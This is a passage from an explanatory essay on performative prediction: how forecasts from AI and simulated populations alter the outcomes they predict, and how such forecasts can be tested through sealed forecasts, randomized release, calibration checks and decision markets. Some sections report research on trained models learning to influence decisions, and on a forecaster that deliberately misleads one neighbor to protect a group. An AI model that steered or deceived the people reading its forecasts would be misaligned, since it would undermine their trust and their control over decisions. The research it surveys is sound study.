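Hudson's remedy is to hire two forecasters and pay each for beating the other. Withholding care makes the outcome easier to predict for both, so neither gains an advantage from it. Suppose both claim that 95% of patients would die with extra care. Either one can win by switching to the true figure of 20%. The hospital goes by the more favorable forecast for each action, so it then gives the care, and the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.16 while her rival's is 0.72. Hudson proves that with this arrangement the hospital takes the action it prefers in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all forecasters the same, all actions the same and all outcomes the same, only those in which one forecaster's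 gain is another's loss can guarantee honesty about the chosen action.

Hudson also tested the idea in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models' forecasts across all the actions improved at first and then became much less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kept improving. Models that had already learned to influence the decision also did so much less once competition was added.

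The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Two simulated populations built on the same language model may make the same mistake, and competition between them would not expose it. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are also less trustworthy, because no outcome tests them. Hudson shows that a decision maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by sometimes choosing at random among the acceptable actions, but a hospital could hardly choose at random whether to give a patient extra care.

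The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecaster can still influence what she orders. For a public forecast, the actions would be the figures a city might publish. Each forecaster would have to predict the ridership that would follow each one, which means estimating the whole response function.

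### Grading only the forecasts that nobody reads

Oesterheld and colleagues note another approach, taken by earlier work including a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, in which an AI predicts a world it cannot affect. A developer can arrange this by sealing a few randomly chosen forecasts before anyone reads them and grading only those. Because nobody reads the graded forecasts, the AI can't improve its score by influencing readers.

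The resulting forecast is accurate if nobody sees it. Suppose the festival has a 70% chance of selling out when no forecast is published. Grading sealed forecasts rewards the AI for saying 70%, but if the organizers publish that figure, the chance rises to 78%. The error would be smaller in a case like the night bus, where residents respond only weakly to the forecast.

Sealing also prevents people from acting on a forecast. If a city makes one bus forecast a year and seals one in 20, it can expect to grade only one every 20 years. Sealing a warning about an outbreak could lead to deaths. The method works best for frequent, low-stakes forecasts, such as predictions of which videos people will watch.

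### When accurate forecasts make people worse off

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts for people who depend on one another. It uses a collective-risk game, in which a group avoids disaster only if enough members pay to prevent it.

For example, suppose ten households on a street each have $1,000 at stake in a flood, and putting out sandbags costs a household $200. The street is safe if at least five households do it. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance that every household loses its $1,000. A household that cares only about its own money puts out sandbags only if it expects exactly four others to do so. If it expects more, the street is safe without its help, and if it expects fewer, its sandbags would be wasted.

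Suppose an AI publishes a list of the households it expects to put out sandbags, and everyone believes the list. If it has five names, each of those households sees four other names and puts out sandbags. The other five households see that the street is safe and do nothing. If the list is empty, nobody puts out sandbags. Both lists are accurate, but the street can expect to keep $9,000 in the first case and $5,000 in the second.

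Retraining usually leads to the empty list. Suppose the developer starts with a random list and then, before each flood season, publishes the names of the households that put out sandbags last time. If the first list has seven names, everyone expects at least six others to act, so nobody does, and the list is empty from then on. With three names, nobody acts because everyone expects too few others to. With four names, the six unlisted households put out sandbags, so the next list has six names, and then nobody acts. Only a first list of five names avoids this outcome. If the first list is equally likely to have any number of names from zero to ten, the street has a 10/11 (91%) chance of ending up unprotected. With 100 households and a requirement of 50, the chance is 99%. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that the chance of ending with no cooperation approaches 100% as the group grows.

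Real households are less calculating. Some would put out sandbags regardless of the list, and few would trust it completely. Góis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions by simulating 20 networked people who trusted the forecasts less after errors. Predictors trained for accuracy still produced very little cooperation unless the required share was 30% or less. Predictors trained for the group's success produced more cooperation but were less accurate.

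Sometimes no accurate forecast leads to a good outcome. Suppose three neighbors live in a row, and each is safe only if at least two thirds of their group, meaning themselves and their next-door neighbors, cooperate. The neighbors at the ends each need the middle neighbor to cooperate. But the middle neighbor is already safe if both ends cooperate, so an accurate forecast gives that neighbor no reason to help. To protect all three, the forecaster would have to mislead the middle neighbor, who would then trust the next forecast less. In one version of this example, the forecaster that helped the group most alternated between misleading the middle neighbor and rebuilding trust.

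### Forecasting or persuasion?

A developer can include the desired outcome in the objective along with accuracy, as Góis and colleagues did in some of their simulations. They also cite a 2023 paper in which Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo suggest learning a single predictor that can serve many, possibly competing, goals. For the messaging app, the 14.6% and 85.4% forecasts are equally accurate, so even a tiny reward for each resident who joins would favor 85.4%.

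In the bank example, a penalty of 0.03 for each bank run, on the same scale as the squared error, is enough to stop the AI from announcing 100%. But the AI would then announce about 3% when the true chance was about 8%, because understating the risk still lowers its error. A safer procedure is to find the honest forecasts first and apply the preference only to those, which here selects 10%.

One objection is that a forecaster who picks a number for its effect is persuading people while appearing to inform them. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that a deliberate self-fulfilling forecast works only while some people don't know it is meant to bring about the outcome. Once everyone knows, it no longer functions as a prediction. The chosen outcome may also serve the forecaster rather than the public. Fybish and Susnjak note that firms with enough influence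 can steer people toward more profitable outcomes, and the app company would gain from announcing 85.4% whether or not residents benefited.

Góis and colleagues reply that pursuing accuracy alone is not neutral either. Several forecasts may be equally correct, so something must determine which one is chosen, even if it is only the number from which training started. They relate this to a debate in philosophy. One side holds that forecasters should account for people's reactions and aim for stable, accurate forecasts. The other side would also judge a forecast by its effects, such as the deaths a pandemic warning prevented. Góis and colleagues reject publishing a forecast the forecaster knows is wrong.

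Their reply is convincing where more than one honest forecast exists. A newspaper that could truthfully print either 10% or 90% will influence the bank's future whichever it prints. It could instead print how likely a run would have been without a forecast, but Góis and colleagues warn that readers may mistake this for a prediction of what will happen now. Their reply does not justify misleading the neighbor in the middle. It also matters little in cases like the night bus, where people respond so weakly that only one forecast would come true.

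The objection about secrecy is also weaker when people mainly want to do what others do. A bank regulator could say openly that forecasts of 10% and 90% of depositors withdrawing their money would both come true, and that it has chosen to publish 10%. Depositors who would leave their money in as long as others did could still follow that forecast, just as British drivers keep left knowing it is only a convention. But openness would undermine the forecast if depositors had taken it as evidence about the bank's finances.

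Herbert Simon's 1954 paper suggests a way to choose an election forecast without favoring a candidate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes Simon's statement that at least one forecast would come true without changing who wins. Others may also come true but defeat the candidate who would have won without a published forecast. A pollster who could tell them apart should publish the first kind. Preserving what would have happened anyway is a reasonable principle for elections but a poor one for flood defense, because it could leave the street without sandbags if nobody would have put any out had there been no forecast.

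### Who should choose

If the choice depends on values, the simulation's developer has no special right to make it. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that governments should not simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, because the most important choices have already been made by the time they see results. They should also get the results in plain language and a formal chance to contest them before anyone uses them to make a recommendation.

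Luo and colleagues worry that a simulation can turn a political question into a technical one. For example, how much a city should spend on a night bus depends on what residents think they owe one another. If the council treats a simulated figure as the answer, authority over the decision passes to whoever built or commissioned the simulation. The same model of how immigrant families behave could also help a government either design better services for them or plan more effective deportations.

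When a forecast fulfills itself, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes how the forecaster can claim only to have made a prediction, and the manager who acted on it only to have relied on one. Nobody may even ask them, because the outcome matches the forecast and nothing seems to have gone wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore want an official record of who commissioned the simulation, who selected the scenarios and who checked the results, and they want someone other than the commissioning agency to control the checking. Their workshop paper reports no trial of these rules, so nobody knows yet how much the rules would slow down a city that turned to simulation to save time.

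Involving residents in the choice is also harder when the forecast is performative. If the transport office shows residents three forecasts and asks which to publish, it has already released all three. It could avoid this by asking them to agree on a rule before it runs the simulation. For example, they might decide that the office should publish only a forecast it expects to come true and, if several qualify, the one with the shortest waits at night. The office could then put the rule on record with the name of the official responsible for applying it.

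## What can still be tested after a forecast has been used

If residents have read the transport office's forecast or officials have acted on it, a match with actual ridership six months later may only mean that the forecast changed what people did. Comparing forecasts with outcomes works for weather because rain doesn't depend on what people read. Zezulka and Genin consider this comparison uninformative for forecasts that guide decisions, such as those in their pneumonia and employment office examples.

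A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can build up an almost flawless one however people respond.

### How to look calibrated whatever people do

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who can choose her forecasts partly at random can always come close to passing a whole collection of calibration checks, even though her forecasts influence the outcomes.

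In the formal definition, the forecaster sees some facts x about a case and announces a probability p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each check is a function c(x, p), between −1 and 1, that sets how much weight a case gets. She passes if, for every check in the collection,

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance and the average covers the outcomes that followed her forecasts.

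If c is always 1, the check tests only whether forecasts and outcomes have the same average, which is what the 1954 papers guaranteed. This check is very easy to pass. In the earlier Covid example, a forecaster who alternates between 0% and 100% passes despite being wrong every time, because her forecasts and the outbreaks both average 50%. A check that gives more weight to high forecasts would detect her errors. Other checks can test the forecasts for coastal towns or older residents separately.

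Perdomo's proof uses a harder problem, a game in which an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the outcome that is worst for the forecaster. Real people's responses cannot be worse for the forecaster than this opponent's, so a method that does well in the game also works on real people, however abruptly they react. The proof therefore doesn't need the response function to be continuous.

One such method, called K29, uses all past errors (y − p) to choose each new forecast. For any candidate figure, it sums these errors, with more weight on past cases that resemble the present one and on past forecasts close to the candidate. If the total is positive at 100%, past forecasts were too low, and K29 forecasts 100%. If the total is negative at 0%, it forecasts 0%. Otherwise the total crosses zero somewhere in between, and K29 forecasts that figure. No outcome the opponent chooses can then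 push the total further in the direction it already leans, so the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts. To turn this into a single forecaster, Perdomo stores the rule from each round and picks one at random for every new case.

The guarantee requires many forecasts. For 100 checks and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula gives a tolerance of about 21 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts and 2 points after a million. These are worst-case limits, so actual results may be much better. A video site could quickly make a million forecasts, which is impossible for a city that makes one a year.

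Perdomo's own example shows how little a good record can mean. An event's chance is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast comes true. But suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time and announces either 50% or 50.1%. The event happens 51% of the time after the lower figure and 49.1% after the higher one, so forecasts and outcomes both average 50.05%. Checks whose weights change gradually with the forecast can hardly tell the two figures apart, so she passes those too. (The proof covers only gradual checks. A separate tally for forecasts of exactly 50% would reveal the one-point error.)

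Her forecasts nevertheless explain none of the variation in outcomes. Her average squared error is about 0.25, no better than if she had guessed 50% every time. If she had announced 0% every time, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and her average squared error would have been 0.01.

A formula that Boeken and colleagues use explains the difference. If the forecast is p and the event's actual chance after release is q, the expected squared error is

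(q − p)² + q × (1 − q).

The forecasts of 50% and 0% both miss the actual chance by one percentage point, so only the second part differs. As at the running club, the second part is lower where the forecast has made the outcome more predictable.

Boeken and colleagues propose grading forecasters on (q − p)² alone. The grader observes n outcomes under the same forecast, uses their average q̂ in place of q, and subtracts q̂ × (1 − q̂)/(n − 1) to remove what chance adds to the squared gap on average. Under this rule the running club would score 0 for announcing 60% and 0.04 for announcing 100%, so exaggerating would no longer earn it a better score. But the score still measures only whether a released forecast came true, not what members would have done without one.

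### Sealed forecasts

To learn what people would have done without seeing a forecast, a forecaster has to withhold some forecasts from them. She should also finalize each forecast before the outcome occurs, as Verasight did for the Senate elections. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, warn that removing names and dates from a prompt about a past event is not a reliable substitute, because the language model can often infer which event it is.

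If the outcome already exists, the forecaster can at least fix her figures before looking at it, as OpenAI's researchers did with their Deployment Simulation forecasts for GPT-5.4. This prevents her from changing them afterward, but it doesn't make the forecast sealed. A sealed forecast must also be kept private, even from the officials who commissioned it.

If a company publishes a cryptographic hash of a sealed forecast file in advance, it can prove later that it didn't alter the forecast. The hash is a short string computed from the file, and it would change if anyone edited the file. The file should also contain some random text, because otherwise anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches.

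Comparing sealed forecasts with outcomes measures the simulation's error about undisturbed behavior, provided nothing leaks. The test fails if the company chooses which forecasts to open. If a worthless method has a 10% chance of landing within two points of the truth each time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 sealed forecasts will look excellent. An outside body should therefore hold all the forecasts and open every one.

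When sealing a forecast would be too dangerous, forecasters can predict a shorter period. Boeken and colleagues mention a preregistered study of Covid forecasts in Germany and Poland that looked only a short way ahead, when new public health measures were unlikely to have much effect on the numbers. This makes the outcome a fairer test of the forecast, but only for the near future. The approach also depends on people reacting slowly, which they may not do if the forecast is widely reported.

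### Releasing the forecast in some towns only

Comparing a sealed forecast with the outcome can reveal an error, but not how publishing the forecast would have changed people's behavior. To measure both, a forecaster needs some places where people see the forecast and some where they don't.

Suppose a regional government wants households in 40 similar towns to sign up for food-waste collection. It simulates those households and forecasts that 60% will sign up. It publishes the forecast in 20 towns chosen at random and withholds it from households and town officials in the other 20. After three months, 60% of households have signed up in the towns where the forecast was published, compared with 45% in the other towns.

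Sign-ups in the sealed towns were 15 points below the forecast, so the simulation overestimated how willing households were to sign up. In the released towns, publishing the forecast raised sign-ups by 15 points, which made them match it. The region would have missed the simulation's error if it had looked only at the released towns.

The region can use both results. In a similar town, it could publish 60% and reasonably expect the figure to come true. If it plans to publish nothing there, it should order trucks for 45%. But it doesn't know what would happen if it published 50%, because it tried only one figure.

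These estimates are uncertain because towns differ for many other reasons. If sign-up rates vary between towns with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 20 towns has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence intervals are then about 9 to 21 points for the effect of release and about 10 to 20 for the simulation's error. Even in the released towns, the apparently perfect forecast could be off by almost 5 points either way. With only five towns in each group, the interval for the effect of release would be about 0 to 30.

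Surveying more households would barely help, because everyone in a town shares the same newspaper, council and weather. The region therefore has only 40 observations of the effect of release, one per town. If each town has 10,000 households, an analyst who treats all 400,000 as independent would report a standard error of 0.16 points, which is 20 times too small. Pairing towns with similar recycling rates before drawing lots would help more. If those rates explain three quarters of the variation between towns, pairing halves the standard error.

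The calculation also assumes that households in sealed towns don't hear the forecast. Suppose they hear about it from friends, and it affects them a quarter as much as it affects households in towns where it was released. The true effect of release is then 15/0.75 = 20 points, and 40% would have signed up if nobody had heard the forecast. The simple comparison would understate both the simulation's error and the effect of release by 5 points.

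Spillover can also reduce sign-ups in the sealed towns. If extra sign-ups in the released towns use up the region's trucks, and the resulting delays lower the sealed towns' sign-up rate by 3 points, then 48% would have signed up there without any release. The effect of release on a town's own households and the simulation's error are then both 12 points.

To reduce spillover, the region could release the forecast by county, so that neighboring towns get the same treatment, but this would make the estimate less precise. Suppose the 40 towns form eight counties of five, and differences between counties account for half of the variation between towns. The standard error would then rise from 3.2 to 5.5 points, and the interval for the effect of release would run from about 2 to 28 points. A region that can include more towns could keep some sealed towns close to released towns and others far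 away. A difference between the near and far sealed towns would be evidence of spillover.

Randomized release can also separate the ways a forecast affects people. The region could give the forecast to households in 10 towns, to officials in another 10, to both in 10 and to nobody in 10. This would show whether sign-ups rose because households followed one another or because officials sent more trucks. The region could estimate the average effect of each route about as precisely as before, but its estimate of whether the two routes reinforce each other would be half as precise.

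A government that does not want to withhold a forecast permanently can stagger its release, giving it to 10 more randomly chosen towns each month. Suppose 20% of households everywhere have signed up before the first release. A month later, the figure is 38% in the first 10 towns and 30% in the towns still waiting. A before-and-after comparison would attribute an 18-point rise to the forecast, although 10 points of that rise would have happened without it. Comparing the first 10 towns with the waiting towns gives an effect of 8 points. Once the last towns have the forecast, no comparison group remains, so this design measures early effects better than lasting ones. The estimate will also be wrong if households in waiting towns know a forecast is coming and put off their decision until they see it.

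### Learning from forecasts already published

Most organizations have never randomized the release of a forecast, but they do have records of past forecasts and outcomes. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) work out when such records are enough to estimate the expected outcome for a person with given characteristics if the forecast about that person had been different.

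Records of past forecasts and outcomes generally can't show how much the forecasts changed the outcomes. Suppose the region always publishes a forecast sign-up rate of p = r + 0.1 for each town, where r is the town's recycling rate, and the actual sign-up rate turns out to be 0.15 + 0.9r. One explanation is that the sign-up rate follows 0.1 + 0.4r + 0.5p, so changing the forecast changes the sign-up rate by half as much. Another is that the forecast has no effect and towns that recycle more also sign up more. Both explanations fit every town exactly. But if the region published a figure 20 points lower, the first implies that sign-ups would drop by 10 points, while the second implies no change. More data won't show which is right, because towns with the same recycling rate always get the same forecast.

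Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records can show whether a forecast changed the behavior it predicted. In one, the published forecasts contain some randomness, for example because an agency adds noise to protect privacy. Towns with the same characteristics then get different figures, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. The comparison can only show the effects of figures that the noise could have produced.

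Simulated populations have some noise of this kind because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If the region asked only 100 simulated households per town, chance alone would move each forecast by about 5 points. The region could later run the simulation many more times to find each town's average forecast, and treat the difference from the published figure as random. The estimated slope of the response would have a standard error of about 0.3 with 40 towns, which is too large to be of much use, and about 0.1 with 400 towns. If the region had asked 5,000 simulated households per town, the forecasts would have varied by only 0.7 points, too little to estimate the response well.

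Records can also be enough to isolate the forecast's effect if the forecasting model is more complicated than the direct relation between characteristics and outcomes. Suppose the region had announced p = r² and knows that the recycling rate's direct effect on sign-ups is linear. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think this situation is common because modern models are so complex. The linearity assumption is the weak point, because a complicated simulated population is no reason to believe that real households are simple. If the direct effect is curved, the region will mistake that curve for an effect of the forecast.

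In the remaining case, forecasts come as labels. If the region calls every town above a cutoff "high uptake", it can compare towns just above the cutoff with towns just below it, as researchers did with Wisconsin's students. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this comparison can reveal the label's effect in all towns, but only if the label adds the same amount to uptake in each one. Without that assumption, the estimate holds only for towns near the cutoff.

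The researchers tested this on US census data with artificial reactions to the forecasts. When the same characteristics always led to the same forecast, giving a model the forecast as an extra input made its predictions worse once a new forecasting system replaced the old one. The extra input improved predictions in the three favorable situations. Because the researchers built the reactions themselves, the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real people satisfy them. The theory also assumes that each person responds only to their own forecast, so it doesn't cover cases where people affect one another, such as by crowding the same bus or talking to neighbors.

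They recommend that organizations record the exact forecast each person or town saw. This takes almost no effort, and without the record nobody can study the forecast's effect later. They also recommend changing a forecasting system in small steps, since conclusions become less reliable the further new forecasts move from old ones.

### Checking predicted reactions on people

A company that claims its simulation can predict how people will react to a forecast can test this claim with an experiment on individuals before any town is involved. Suppose simulated households that read "60% will sign up" are 16 points more likely to sign up than those that read "40%". The company records this prediction, then shows each figure to 1,000 real people chosen at random. If 54% of those shown the higher figure sign up, and 50% of those shown the lower one, the difference is 4 points, with a 95% confidence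 interval from about 0 to 8. The simulation predicted the right direction but greatly exaggerated the reaction. Both figures should be honest forecasts, perhaps from two versions of the simulation, so that the experiment doesn't mislead anyone.

The experiment should measure actual sign-ups, because the turnout studies found a clear effect only when voting cost money. Like the Danish poll experiments, this experiment measures only first reactions.

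The company should compare totals or probabilities rather than count how many individual answers match. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) points out that a person's recorded answer is only one of several they might have given. Suppose a commuter takes the bus on 50% of days, drives on 30% and cycles on 20%. A perfect simulation would give those probabilities, with the bus as the most likely choice. If she happens to drive on the day of the survey, counting matches would score that simulation below one that always predicts driving.

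To get a better target, Wang and colleagues had 193 people answer 100 questions by dividing balls among the possible answers according to how likely they were to give each one. The region could ask households about a published forecast in the same way, although people may not know these likelihoods very well.

Some checks need hardly any human data. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked language models to rate the harm of false claims as men, as women and as an average person. If men's average rating is 2 and women's is 4, the average for everyone cannot be 5. Only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt kept the overall rating between the men's and women's ratings on at least 80% of claims. None of the nine models passed every check, but the newest was GPT-5-mini, so current models may do better.

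The same arithmetic applies to reactions to a forecast. If a published forecast raises sign-ups by 4 points among simulated men and 8 points among simulated women, the rise for the two groups combined must be between 4 and 8 points. A simulation that fails this check isn't worth testing in an experiment, though a simulation can pass and still be wrong about both groups.

### When conditional forecasts remove the effect

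Suppose a town official receives a confidential report with a conditional forecast that 50% of households will sign up if trucks come weekly and 35% will if trucks come every two weeks. The report may change which schedule the official picks. But households never see it, so it doesn't change how they respond to either schedule, and both figures can be right whichever schedule the official picks.

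Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast, one that predicts the outcome of each possible action, exists whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken. A forecaster who knows only which things influence which can't be sure that one exists in any other case. They give the example of climate scientists who forecast temperatures for different levels of air pollution. Governments may pollute less after reading the report, but the temperature that follows from a given level of pollution stays the same.

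If the town publishes its report, the guarantee no longer holds. Households that read "50% with weekly trucks" may sign up because they expect others to, so the response to weekly trucks now depends on the published figure. Adding that figure to the forecast's conditions would restore the guarantee, but the forecaster would then need to know how sign-ups vary with the published figure under each schedule.

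Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the decision reflects something the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose half the towns are keen on recycling and would reach 60% under either schedule, while the rest would reach 40% under either. Officials know which kind of town they run, and those in the keen towns choose weekly trucks. Forecasts of 60% with weekly trucks and 40% without will be right in every town, although the schedule makes no difference. An official who switched to weekly trucks because of these figures would waste money.

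*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, describes a similar problem in betting markets, where it could make a chief executive look worth keeping when the company should dismiss them. The post suggests giving forecasters the decision maker's information, or letting people who have it take part, and announcing clearly when a decision is about to be made. It also calls the problem rare overall, which may be true for company boards, but officials who choose local services usually know a good deal about their towns that a simulation leaves out.

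For decisions about individuals, Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting what would happen to each person with and without help. In their employment office example, an accurate risk score isn't enough to decide whether training should go first to people at moderate or high risk, because it doesn't measure how much training would help them. In their analysis of the Swiss data, putting high-risk workers first narrowed the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. Both sides of the dispute could have had what they wanted, but they could have learned this only from forecasts for both options.

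### Options that nobody takes

Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about every action that might follow the forecast, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that won't. Only observational correctness can be tested against outcomes, because nobody observes what a rejected option would have led to.

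Researchers have studied this most closely in decision markets, where people trade contracts on what will happen under each possible action and the decision maker uses the prices to choose an action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains that some actions can then be worth more to an expert than others, which was also the problem at Hudson's hospital. According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, a trader who distorts the prices for rejected actions loses nothing, because the market cancels those trades. A truck company could push down the price of contracts on collection every two weeks, and once the town had rejected that option, nobody could show the price was wrong.

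The standard solution is to choose partly at random, while still strongly favoring the option that looks best. Suppose the town picks weekly trucks with 90% probability and the other schedule with 10%, then divides each forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. A score for the less likely schedule is multiplied by ten, which offsets its being chosen only a tenth of the time. On average, the forecaster earns what she would if the town could try both schedules, so she gains nothing by steering the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance.

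Wang and Pfeiffer point out that a decision maker who randomizes must sometimes take an action with a worse forecast. If running trucks every two weeks reduces sign-ups by 15 points, a 10% chance of choosing that schedule reduces them by 1.5 points on average. A 1% chance reduces them by only 0.15 points and, in theory, still makes honest forecasting the forecaster's best strategy.

A small chance of choosing the less popular schedule can give forecasters good incentives but produce too little evidence to check their forecasts. If 40 towns each give that schedule a 1% chance, there is a 67% probability that none of them tries it. With a 10% chance, about four towns will try it on average, which is enough to measure its sign-up rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

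Randomizing also makes retraining much simpler. The running club needed about ten rounds to get close to a correct and stable forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that a single round on enough data produces one if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and every action always has some chance of being chosen.

Randomizing isn't always acceptable, as Hudson's hospital example showed. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker can instead ask one expert to recommend an action, and set the reward so that the expert gains most by recommending the best one. Boeken and colleagues describe such a reward, which depends on how well things turn out for the decision maker and includes a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action attractive. Setting the bonus requires knowing roughly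 how much better the best action is than the next best, and the forecasts for rejected actions still go untested.

Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring predictions against proxies instead of actual outcomes, so that the decision maker can always take the action that looks best. The scores are only as good as the proxies, and a second simulation built on the same language model would be a poor proxy.

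### Which evidence supports which claim

A company that sells simulated populations, or a city that uses one, could make any of the claims below about a forecast. Evidence for one claim is often little help in judging the others.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Our simulated people answer as real people do today." | Answers fixed in advance, compared with a survey of people who haven't seen them | People may act differently from how they answer |
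| "This is what will happen if nobody sees the forecast." | A complete set of sealed forecasts, compared with outcomes | Leaks, or officials who act on the forecast |
| "The forecast will come true after we publish it." | Outcomes in similar places that saw the same figure | The forecast may have caused the outcome, and other figures might also come true |
| "Our probabilities are calibrated." | Many forecasts, checked by group and by stated probability | Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative or harmful |
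| "Publishing the forecast raised sign-ups by 15 points." | Random or staggered release across many towns | Spillover, or too few towns |
| "A lower figure would have led to fewer sign-ups." | Random variation in the published figure, or past records under strong assumptions | The result may not hold outside the range of figures tried |
| "Our simulation predicts how people react to a forecast." | Predictions recorded before an experiment in which real people see different figures | First reactions may not last, and individuals may react differently from whole towns |
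| "If you choose this option, 50% will sign up." | Outcomes where somebody chose it, if the forecast had no other route to the outcome | Places that choose the option may differ from the rest |
| "The option you rejected would have done worse." | Random choice between the options in some places | Too few places may try the rejected option |
| "Using our forecasts leads to better decisions." | Outcomes for decision makers who received forecasts at random, compared with those who didn't | The benefit may depend on how they used the forecasts |
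| "No other model would have a lower error after release." | Release of the alternatives, each judged on the behavior that follows it | Nobody can release every alternative, and the lowest error may come from steering |
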